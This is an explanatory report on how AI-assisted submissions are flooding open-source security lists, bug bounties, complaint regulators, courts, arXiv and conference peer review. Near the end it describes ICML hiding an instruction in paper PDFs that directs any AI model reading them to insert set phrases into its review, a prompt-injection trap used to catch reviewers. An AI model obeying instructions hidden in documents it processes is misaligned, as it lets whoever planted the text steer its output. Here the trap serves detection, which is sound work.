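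Stenberg acknowledged that openness doesn't reduce the total work on each report, though outsiders can share it. He also wants to make use of the many researchers who feed curl's fixes to AI models to look for gaps whenever the team announces a set of them. If the work happens in public, those researchers can find the gaps before the release rather than after it. However, attackers also learn about minor flaws a little earlier.

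The curl team had discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, which would have saved more time. But under the CVE programme's appeals process, someone else can assign a CVE number to a genuine flaw if curl declines to, and the team would have to deal with it anyway. Stenberg plans instead to be stricter about what counts as a security flaw. Many recent reports describe strange combinations of options that an AI model tried but no real application would use.

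By May 2026, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in nearly thirty years. The total was 215 in early September, and the October release added 22 more. About a fifth of curl's published vulnerabilities therefore came out in a little over five months.

### The Linux kernel's security list

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. People report security flaws in it to a private mailing list, where a small group of developers sorts them. One of those developers, Willy Tarreau, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the list got two or three reports a week about two years earlier. He said that the number rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, entirely because of AI-written junk, and that since the start of 2026 it had been five to ten a day, at least ten times the original rate.

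Most of the new kernel reports were correct, and the group had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. The kernel's reports went from junk to mostly accurate at about the same time as curl's did.

The developers also began to receive duplicate reports of the same bug from different people every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Several researchers would point similar AI tools at the same code and find the same flaw. Because the list is private, none of them could see that somebody else had already reported it. Unlike a fabricated report, a duplicate is accurate and doesn't lower the share of reports that are valid. But it is still nearly worthless to the person who has to read it, recognise it and point the sender to a fix from several weeks ago.

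In April 2026, Tarreau proposed new instructions for people reporting bugs. He wrote in *Documentation* (2026) that most bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones, and that they used up triage capacity needed for other reports. His draft spells out what doesn't count as a security bug, such as a flaw that an attacker can use only after taking full control of the machine. It tells reporters to write to the developers responsible for the affected code, and to copy in the security team only if there are two or fewer of those developers.

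Under the draft, reports of flaws found with AI should be short, in plain text, and free of speculation about terrible consequences. They should include a reproducer and a proposed fix that the reporter has tested. Developers may ignore reports that fall short. But the draft tells people who are unsure whether a flaw is serious to report it privately, because the team would rather read a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. The rules are meant to reduce false positives without missing many more real vulnerabilities, which depends on reporters knowing which of their findings are borderline.

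Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, went further in May. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, he called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable" and pointed developers to new instructions under which bugs found with AI count as public from the start. Reporters now send them openly to the relevant developers. Torvalds argued that such bugs are more or less by definition not secret, because an attacker can find them by running the same widely available tools. Hiding the reports mainly hides them from other honest researchers. The kernel's older instructions already made a similar exception for the output of automated scanners that anyone could run.

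That argument is strongest for flaws that are easy to find. It is weaker for a flaw that took an unreleased model or weeks of skilled effort to find, since attackers may be months away from finding it themselves. curl's maintainers decide whether to keep a flaw secret based on its severity. The flaw that Tong reported in September came from an AI scan, and they kept the details secret for a month while they prepared a fix. On a strict reading of Torvalds's rule, it would have been public on the first day. The kernel developers' case for openness is stronger where duplicate reports are the main problem, but curl's rule is safer where a single flaw could do great damage.

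### What the platforms count

HackerOne handles reports for thousands of organisations, so its figures depend less on what happens to any one project. It says submissions in 2026 were up 76 percent on the year before and reached a record in March. About a quarter of the findings were confirmed as exploitable, and that share had held steady.

People sometimes describe the 76 percent rise as almost all noise. With a steady valid rate, that can't be right, because the number of valid reports must have risen by 76 percent too. For every 100 reports the year before:

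| | Year before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 176 |
| Confirmed exploitable (25%) | 25 | 44 |
| Not confirmed | 75 | 132 |

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, made the same point in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. The confirmed flaws may also have become more dangerous, as the share graded critical or high rose to 32 percent from the usual 26 to 28 percent. If both figures hold, the number of serious flaws roughly doubled. HackerOne sells services for handling these reports, so it gains if customers believe the problem is real and growing, but it would also gain from complaints about junk.

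Unconfirmed reports did increase, accounting for 57 of the 76 additional reports in the table, and somebody had to read every one. GitHub, which runs a bounty for flaws in its own service, complained in *Raising the bar* of a sharp increase in reports that didn't show any real security impact. Many gave no way to reproduce the flaw, or described attacks that would work only in theory. A security team can easily get many more reports in the same year, both worthless and genuine.

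The pattern was less clear in 2025, because junk didn't reach everyone at once. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, a rival platform, told TechCrunch that July that Bugcrowd was getting about 500 more submissions a week. Most submissions involved AI in some way, but Ellis had not yet seen a significant spike in low-quality ones. That same month, curl reported that 5 percent of its submissions were valid.

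The Internet Bug Bounty stopped for nearly the opposite reason to curl's. Since 2012, a group of software companies had used it to pay people who found flaws in widely shared open-source software. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, with 80 percent going to people who found flaws and 20 percent towards fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme paused new submissions in 2026. HackerOne explained that AI was finding flaws faster and more widely, which had upset the balance between finding them and being able to fix them.

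Spending four-fifths of the money on finding flaws made sense when finding them was slow and hard. Once a cheap scan can turn up dozens, the same reward mostly adds to a backlog that nobody has time to clear. But a pause also takes away the fifth of the money that supported fixes. Node.js, widely used software for running JavaScript on servers, suspended its own bounty because it lost its funding, according to its notice *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

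### More flaws found than fixed

In 2025, curl was mostly struggling with the number of invalid reports it received. By late 2026, curl and many other teams were struggling to keep up with valid ones. On HackerOne, the number of valid reports still open rose by 131 percent between 2024 and 2026 (HackerOne, 2026), even though the average time to resolve a critical finding fell by 61 percent.

The same is happening to software in general. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for all of 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

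The widest gap between finding and fixing is in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), which puts the fixed share at about 4 percent. Some fixes may not have been recorded yet, and maintainers have had little time to address recent reports. Even with five times as many fixes, nearly four out of five flaws would still be open.

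A team can't safely discard this backlog as it would junk reports, because each flaw remains until somebody fixes it. Stenberg expects attackers to do well until projects find the people and time to catch up.

Torvalds and Stenberg have both asked people who report flaws to send a patch too. Stenberg says a patch that gets 80 percent of the way to a fix is still valuable. Anthropic, Aisle and other companies that scan code on a large scale are better able to write patches than a volunteer with three hours a week. Someone on the project still has to read each patch before merging it, because a bad one can break curl on billions of devices.

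## Are fraud-reporting and complaint services being flooded?

Some complaint services are badly overloaded, but there is less evidence than in software security that AI-written submissions are the cause. AI can add to their work in two ways. It helps criminals defraud more people, who then file more genuine reports. It also helps people write complaints and claims, some of them false, duplicated or padded. Police statistics on AI mostly measure the first effect. Regulators and courts worry more about the second, but few of them have tried to measure it.

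### What happens to a fraud report

Americans who lose money to online crime can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Staff analyse the complaints and refer them to investigators in the FBI or other agencies. If a victim reports a bank transfer quickly, a recovery team can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, so delays in reading complaints can cost victims money. In 2025, IC3 referred more than 5,700 reports of sexual blackmail involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose queue is also overloaded.

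The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints, or 2.2 percent, as AI-related. The label covers crimes that involved AI, such as a scam using a cloned voice, and doesn't show whether AI wrote the complaint. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints rose by 27 percent while reported losses grew fivefold. A flood of baseless complaints would probably have raised the number of complaints faster than the losses.

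In the UK, Report Fraud replaced the much-criticised Action Fraud on December 4, 2025, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud*. Victims report online or by phone and get a crime reference number. A central team overseen by the City of London Police then assesses the report and passes intelligence to police forces. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the official description of this process was almost identical to Action Fraud's. Report Fraud's first annual assessment also covers cases where victims thought AI was a factor, according to Sims's *City of London Police issues inaugural Report Fraud Annual Assessment*.

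Neither service's headline figures include the share of reports that lead to an investigation, but older British figures suggest that few lead to charges. In the year to March 2022, police and industry bodies recorded more than 900,000 fraud offences, while the National Audit Office counted about 4,800 that led to a charge or summons, or about one in 200. That year ended eight months before ChatGPT came out, so British police were already unable to pursue most fraud before anyone could have flooded them with machine-written reports.

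### Banks that report to be safe

In the United States, banks also report suspected crime by sending suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Software flags an unusual payment, an employee looks into it, and if it still seems suspicious, the bank usually has 30 days to file a report. Police and other agencies can then search the reports for names and accounts.

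The law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report, but banks that fail to report can face heavy penalties. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included leaving suspicious transactions unreported. Banks therefore have good reason to report doubtful payments mainly to protect themselves, much as online platforms do with the CyberTipline. The economist Előd Takáts has compared this to crying wolf. In his model, raising the fine for not reporting beyond a certain point makes banks report so much that the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

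The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. The share that proved useful was probably higher, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and the institute's members would like to file fewer reports.

FinCEN received about 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. These totals don't separate reports that software drafted from those that people wrote, so we can't tell from them whether automated drafting has changed the volume. Automated drafting could easily increase it, because writing up a case takes an employee time, which gives the bank some reason to drop a weak one. If a language model writes the report in seconds, the bank saves very little time by not filing, while the penalty for a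 missed case is as large as before.

### Six million complaints, mostly about credit reports

The clearest flood of complaints is at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2025, 88 percent concerned credit or consumer reports, the files that lenders and landlords check before accepting someone.

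The CFPB forwards most complaints to the company concerned, usually within a day. The company then has 15 days to respond, or 60 in harder cases. Companies therefore do most of the reading, especially the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which were the subject of 5.1 million complaints. There are far fewer complainants than complaints, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session.

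Companies returned about 469,800 complaints, or 8 percent of those they received, because they suspected the consumer of fraud. A single credit bureau made more than 90 percent of those returns, while all other companies together made fewer than 47,000, or less than 1 percent of all complaints received. The bureau may have been stricter than its rivals or may have attracted more fraud, but either way it was judging complaints against itself. The CFPB separately found 7 percent of all complaints "not actionable", which doesn't necessarily mean they were false.

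The CFPB says AI tools "empower bad actors to flood the system", but it gives no count of AI-written complaints. It also blames credit-repair firms and social media influencers. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the CFPB offered no evidence of widespread abuse and accuses it of putting up barriers at the credit bureaus' request.

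### Copied letters

Good evidence shows mass copying of complaints, though copying isn't necessarily abuse. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared all 3.8 million complaint texts that the CFPB had published since 2015, using an AI model to prepare the results. After masking names, dates and amounts, McKenna found that 43 percent of all the complaints, and 59 percent of those from 2025, were exact copies of at least one other. Nearly a quarter of all the published texts were versions of the same 204 letters.

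Many of these letters are for sale. The most common one, which demands deletions on privacy grounds, costs $5 to $15 online and also spreads through TikTok videos. Another letter, based on a misquoted 1926 court case, had circulated since the early 2000s. After a TikTok video about it in November 2024, people filed more than 28,000 complaints that used its wording in one year.

McKenna attributes much of the copying to "credit washing", in which people dispute accurate debts as errors or identity theft until a credit bureau removes them. Under US law, a bureau must block information within four business days of receiving a valid identity-theft report. Complaints citing that rule rose from 52 in 2015 to about 140,000 in 2025.

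McKenna acknowledges that a shared letter doesn't prove a claim is false. Two of the templates were the Federal Trade Commission's sample letter, with "dispute" changed to "delete". Companies provided a remedy, such as a correction or deletion, in 46 percent of complaints from the most widespread families of letters, and in 21 percent of the rest. McKenna takes this as proof that the strategy works. But some of the people who complained may have had real errors in their files, and a credit bureau may also find it cheaper to delete an entry than to argue about it.

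The copying is also weak evidence of AI use. Letters from these families already made up 36 percent of longer complaints in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November of that year. Only 103 complaints still contained a chatbot's opening line, such as an offer to help with the draft. The number of AI-written complaints must be far higher, but a search for copies tends to miss them because a language model can word each one differently.

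*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from January 2022 to August 2024. It compared the mix of words in the complaints with the mixes typical of human and machine writing, and estimated that language models had helped with about 18 percent of the text by the end of that period. The method works only on large collections of text, so it can't show which complaints involved AI or which were unfounded.

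### Fewer complaints, longer letters

At the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, AI seems to have increased the length of submissions more than their number. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small early sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35 percent of replies to its initial assessments. Some replies cited laws or past decisions that didn't exist. Paid representatives had answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with submissions of about 200 pages that were full of inaccuracies. A caseworker reading at two minutes a page would need more than six hours to get through one.

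Over the same period, new complaints fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 a year later. A new £250 fee for representatives, charged after their first ten cases in a year, probably contributed to the fall, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). Complaints about car finance and credit cards also fell sharply from the previous year's peak. The ombudsman upheld 27 percent of the cases it resolved in the last quarter of 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS publishes quarterly complaints data* (2026). Many people sincerely believe in complaints that turn out to be wrong, so the other 73 percent weren't necessarily abusive. The ombudsman gave no separate figure for AI-assisted cases.

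Other services also report rising numbers of complaints and attribute at least part of the work to AI. Australia's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from a year earlier. It said that AI-written complaints could include irrelevant facts or inapplicable legal arguments (Capital Brief, *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, for both the figures and the statement). Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to keep their complaints short and to the point (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

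None of this shows how much of the rise is due to AI. *Generative complaints* used freedom-of-information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies. The overall trend was upward, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

### Courts and other public services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), the widest survey so far, has the same limitation. The researchers used language models to search for surges in demand across 12 countries, and people checked the results. They began with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases in which an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of these cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Most senders were ordinary people acting in good faith, and the strain was moderate.

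The researchers selected cases in which somebody had already blamed AI, so the collection can't show how common such surges are or whether AI caused them. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released. But the researchers may also have missed many cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with short boxes.

Some of the more serious examples come from courts. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, largely attributed a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In US federal courts, people without lawyers have brought a growing share of cases since 2022, and their filings have become longer. Schmitz and colleagues presume AI is the reason, but they don't say how many of these claims the courts found baseless.

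Tomlinson and Meers (2026) report in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge in England, expects many more civil claims because AI can create them for free. This is a forecast, but a reasonable one. Courts generally have to deal with every properly filed claim, so they can't handle a surge by leaving most claims unread, as a fraud service can with reports.

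### Altered photographs and fake certificates

Insurers worry more about the evidence attached to a claim than about its wording. A customer can now add a dent to a photograph of a car in seconds, and a claims handler may have to send someone to inspect the car. In 2024, Allianz UK said that cases of manipulated images and documents had risen by 300 percent in a year. That figure covers only the fakes its own fraud investigators caught, and it includes edits made with ordinary phone apps. Without the underlying numbers, it also can't show what share of all claims were false.

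Public benefits programs face the same problem. In Brazil, according to Schmitz and colleagues, people have tried to obtain disability payments with AI-generated medical certificates, and the authorities have responded with tools to detect them. A few convincing fakes could cost an insurer or a government more than thousands of rambling letters, because each accepted fake leads to a payment.

### Access or abuse?

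A rise in complaints may also be a good sign, because complicated forms and legal language have kept some people from claiming what they are owed. AI can help them by translating, putting events in order and explaining which rule applies. The Financial Ombudsman Service says this can particularly help vulnerable people and those who struggle to express themselves in writing, and that a clear, accurate submission also speeds up its work.

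The study of 687,241 complaints offers some support for this view. It estimated that about 20 percent of the text was AI-assisted in areas with fewer university graduates, compared with 17 percent elsewhere. If people in those areas were using AI to describe real problems, the extra complaints are valid, and the remedy is more staff or simpler procedures. But credit-repair firms may also find more customers in such areas, which could explain the difference instead.

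The best test would be whether the share of successful cases falls as the number of cases rises. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances in the German social courts. But if claimants kept winning at the same rate, a 55 percent rise in cases would mean 55 percent more people receiving benefits that an agency had wrongly refused them.

Measures against abuse can easily shut out people with genuine complaints. The CFPB now tells consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days before complaining to the regulator. A consumer advocate quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* warned against limiting how many complaints can come from one internet address. Dozens of complaints from the same address might come from a credit-repair firm, or from people who use a public library because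 they have no internet at home.

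## What has happened to scientific peer review?

Researchers now write papers faster than their colleagues can review them, and some reviewers have started leaving the reading to AI. Part of the growth in papers is ordinary, and part comes from a boom in research about AI. Since late 2025, AI tools that can do much of the work on a paper have probably contributed more than either of these.

### Who reads the papers

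When a scientist submits a paper to a journal, an editor decides whether it deserves a full review and, if so, usually asks two or three specialists to assess it. Journals rarely pay them. Scientists review because they need others to review their own papers, and because universities treat it as part of the job. Most people who can judge a paper also write similar ones, so writing more papers leaves them less time to review.

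Large machine-learning conferences do the same work in one batch. Thousands of reviewers score papers within a few weeks, senior researchers called area chairs weigh the reviews, and programme chairs oversee the final decisions. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), nearly every paper must have an author who reviews other submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

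A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review. The largest preprint server is arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and several other fields. Its moderators, who are also volunteers, check that a submission is original research of interest to scholars and belongs in its category. They don't vouch for the results or give the authors feedback. A moderator therefore spends much less time on each paper than a peer reviewer would, but has to handle many more papers.

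### arXiv's cap

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). The last of these monthly totals also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit. Moderators could already restrict people who submitted unusually many papers, but they had relied on a rough idea of how many one person could plausibly write. AI had made that harder to judge. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

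arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. Its complaint was about what people were sending: thin papers on narrow questions, dense AI-written ones, and "salami" papers, where researchers slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were using up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026).

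The cap followed three other restrictions within a year. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting literature reviews and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. The first rule reduces the work of arXiv's moderators by relying on journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also short of time. The Decoder reported that arXiv might extend that rule to other fields.

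In October 2026, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 52 percent more than in October 2025. It was also more than in September 2026, which had the same number of weekdays, so the calendar doesn't explain that rise. Submissions rose despite the cap, though they might have risen more without it.

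### Why limiting each person may not limit the total

A cap on how many papers each person can submit works best if a few people submit most of them. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, tested whether this was the case in mathematics, the field with the largest increase. He compared all mathematics papers from September 2025 with those from September 2026, excluding any also listed under computer science.

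| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 |
| Different authors | 8,267 | 13,536 |
| Authors with more than five papers that month | 3 | 53 |
| Papers with a single author | 1,142 | 3,049 |

An increase in the number of authors accounted for about two-thirds of the growth, higher output per author for 18 percent, and smaller teams for the other 15 percent. Most of the extra papers came from people who wrote only one or two that month, which the cap allows, although prolific authors also became more common.

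The cap can only affect a paper if at least one of its authors has three or more papers in the same month. In September 2026, that was true of 23.5 percent of mathematics papers. The share that the cap stops must be much lower, because each of those authors can still submit two papers and their co-authors can submit others. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the rule in this way. An author with four papers ready in October can also hold two until November, which spreads out the work but doesn't reduce it.

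Dietterich may still be right about where moderators' time goes. The public records list only the papers that arXiv posted, so they can't show how many rejected papers came from heavy submitters or how long moderators spent on them. A cap could save moderators a good deal of time even while the monthly total keeps rising, so the waiting time for an ordinary paper would be a better measure of success. Research funders have set similar caps on grant applications.

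### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Contaldi fitted a long-run trend to arXiv's monthly totals, allowing for seasons and weekdays, and then searched for dates when the growth rate changed, without using an AI detector. Before the pandemic and for some time after it, submissions grew by about 9 percent a year. The first change came in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and was entirely due to computer science, where research on AI was booming. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work on their own for long stretches. This time growth sped up in most fields outside AI, but not in the AI categories.

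| Papers | Growth per year, January 2022 to November 2025 | Compared with that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24% | 6% above |
| Artificial intelligence (within computer science) | 47% | 5% below |
| Everything outside computer science | 8% | 17% above |
| Mathematics | 7% | 27% above |
| Astrophysics | 8% | 9% above |
| Quantitative biology | 14% | 12% below |

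Monthly submissions have doubled since September 2024, rising by about 19,800. At the old growth rate of 9 percent a year, they would have risen by about 3,900. At the 15 percent rate that the boom in AI research had produced by 2025, they would have risen by about 6,800. That leaves about 13,000 papers a month, or two-thirds of the increase, that neither ordinary growth nor the boom explains.

AI tools are the most likely cause of most of that remainder. Growth was largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk, and smallest in those that depend on experiments or observations. Single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70 percent in a year, as one would expect if AI were doing work that used to require a colleague. Experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements, had no comparable shift to single authors.

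Mathematics grew fastest, although in the only survey of its kind, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent and economists and social scientists the most likely. Contaldi suggests that growth depends on how well AI can do a field's core work, whichever product people use. That is plausible, since a coding agent isn't the obvious tool for proving theorems, but Contaldi proposed it after seeing the result. The method can't show which papers involved AI or whether they are any good.

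Contaldi's own paper shows how much faster AI can make producing a paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interventions from Contaldi. Contaldi estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Checking the paper would take a reviewer about the same time either way.

### Do people who write with AI publish more?

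An earlier study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tracked individual authors across 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). The researchers judged from the mix of words in each abstract whether AI had helped to write it, and counted authors as adopters from their first such abstract. Compared with similar authors who hadn't adopted AI, adopters went on to post 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN. The researchers excluded core AI fields so that the boom there wouldn't inflate the result.

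According to Contaldi, three economists, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, have since challenged the way the study dates adoption. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written abstracts, someone who posts one paper in a month has a 5 percent chance of seeming to adopt AI that month, while someone who posts four has a chance of nearly 19 percent. Authors therefore tend to be counted as adopting AI in months when they post more papers for other reasons. When the economists assigned adoption by a placebo rule, they still found an increase in output. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that the timing of adoption might depend on productivity, and that their study didn't establish cause.

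The overall totals are another reason to treat the study's estimate with caution. If a fifth of authors had adopted AI by mid-2024 and each wrote 36 percent more, total output would have been about 7 percent higher. But outside computer science, arXiv grew no faster between 2022 and 2025 than it had before. Either few authors had adopted AI, or chatbots of that period raised output by less than the study estimated.

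*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers a similar period, with 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. It estimates that AI-altered text was more common in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and among first authors who posted often. The link with frequent posting could mean that AI makes authors prolific, or that prolific authors are quicker to try AI.

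### Formulaic papers from public health data

The best evidence that low-quality papers are being mass-produced comes from health research. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. An author can pick one possible risk factor, such as vitamin D, and one condition, such as depression, test whether the two are associated, and write up the result. Free software automates much of this process.

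*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers of this kind in 147 journals. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

The formula can produce papers almost without end. The 341 papers covered 169 risk factors and 138 conditions, which make more than 23,000 possible pairs. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5 percent of the time. Even if none of the pairs were really related, more than 1,100 would meet that standard by chance.

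Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for testing many ideas on the same data to the 28 papers that linked something to depression. Only 13 of the 28 links remained statistically significant. The evidence for the other 15 is much weaker than it looked, though they may still be true, and statisticians can disagree about how many tests to correct for. Some papers also used only part of the available data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years, and two studied the measure's link with diabetes over different periods.

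The researchers suspect AI and paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced or invented papers to people who need publications. But they didn't test any of the papers for AI, and the first big jump came in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT was released. Ready-made data tools and pressure to publish must explain part of the growth, and AI may have sped it up later.

A year later, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 36 health datasets in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They forecast the number of papers using each dataset from its record between 2014 and 2022, and found that nine datasets had far more papers than forecast. Together, these nine were used in 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than predicted. The number of papers mentioning genomics, the comparison group, grew by a factor of only 1.4. Titles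 also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 to 69 percent.

Some of the 11,577 extra papers must be sound, because a dataset can grow popular for good reasons, but nobody can tell which ones from a count of titles. Journals published all of these papers, so reviewers had presumably read them. At two reviewers each, the extra papers would have needed about 23,000 reviews in a year, not counting reviews of papers that journals rejected.

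Byrne and Stender mention accounts of similar manuscripts overwhelming some journals in *More science friction for less science fiction* (2025). Two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, responded by refusing to consider studies based on NHANES alone, as Ide and Nakayama noted in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (2026). An editor can apply that rule in seconds, but it also excludes careful studies for which NHANES is the right source, unless their authors can add evidence from elsewhere.

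### Reviews that nobody wrote

In mathematics, papers per author rose by 27 percent in a year, so if everyone did a fair share of reviewing, each author would have 27 percent more to do. The growing number of authors should eventually bring more reviewers, but some of the newcomers may not be experienced enough to review.

Reviewers were under obvious strain at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of just over four each (ICLR, 2026). A careful review can take several hours, so four could take two or three working days on top of a normal job.

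Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analysed about 75,800 of the reviews and judged 21 percent, or nearly 16,000, to be fully AI-generated. It separately counted reviews that people had only polished with AI. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* warns that such classifiers are imperfect and seem to have missed some obvious cases. If the figure is roughly right, the average paper got about three reviews with some human work in them, rather than four.

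Some of the machine-written reviews did harm. One listed too much empty space as a flaw, probably because the model couldn't see the paper's figures. In another case, the authors withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated. It isn't clear whether AI reviews are harsher or more lenient overall, since Pangram found that they gave higher scores, while earlier analyses found the opposite.

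ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. Area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews themselves, and reviewers whom they repeatedly flagged for poor work would lose their place in future years. This avoided punishing people solely on a detector's result, but it gave area chairs more to read.

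ICLR's organisers treated papers similarly. Software looked up every reference and flagged those that didn't seem to exist. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair and then the programme chairs therefore checked each flagged paper, so that at least three people looked at a paper before ICLR rejected it. ICLR turned away 779 papers without a full review that year, partly for invented references.

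Some authors also seem to have submitted several slightly different versions of the same paper, sometimes using AI to reword it. Each version goes to its own reviewers, so three versions of one study can occupy a dozen people. ICLR promised severe consequences but has not published a count of such papers. ICML, which calls this practice "thinly sliced contributions", required authors to cite and discuss their other related submissions to the conference. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, screened position papers for AI-written text in 2026.

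### ICML rejects 497 papers

ICML tried a stricter approach to reviewers, with two policies for 2026. Policy A banned AI in reviewing, apart from incidental uses such as spell-checking, while Policy B let reviewers use it to help understand papers and polish their writing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explained in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that no one who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

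To catch reviewers using AI, the organisers then hid in every paper's PDF an instruction that only an AI model would read, telling it to include two phrases in its review. They chose each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person checked each match. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

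ICML caught 506 reviewers using AI in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the conference's total, after they had agreed not to use it. Of these, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers they had submitted. ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, or about 2 percent of submissions. It also deleted the 795 reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of theirs.

This result is consistent with Pangram's 21 percent. ICML counted only people who had accepted the ban, and the trap mostly caught those who gave the whole PDF to a model and pasted in the answer. The trap was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, and anyone who had heard of it could avoid it, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

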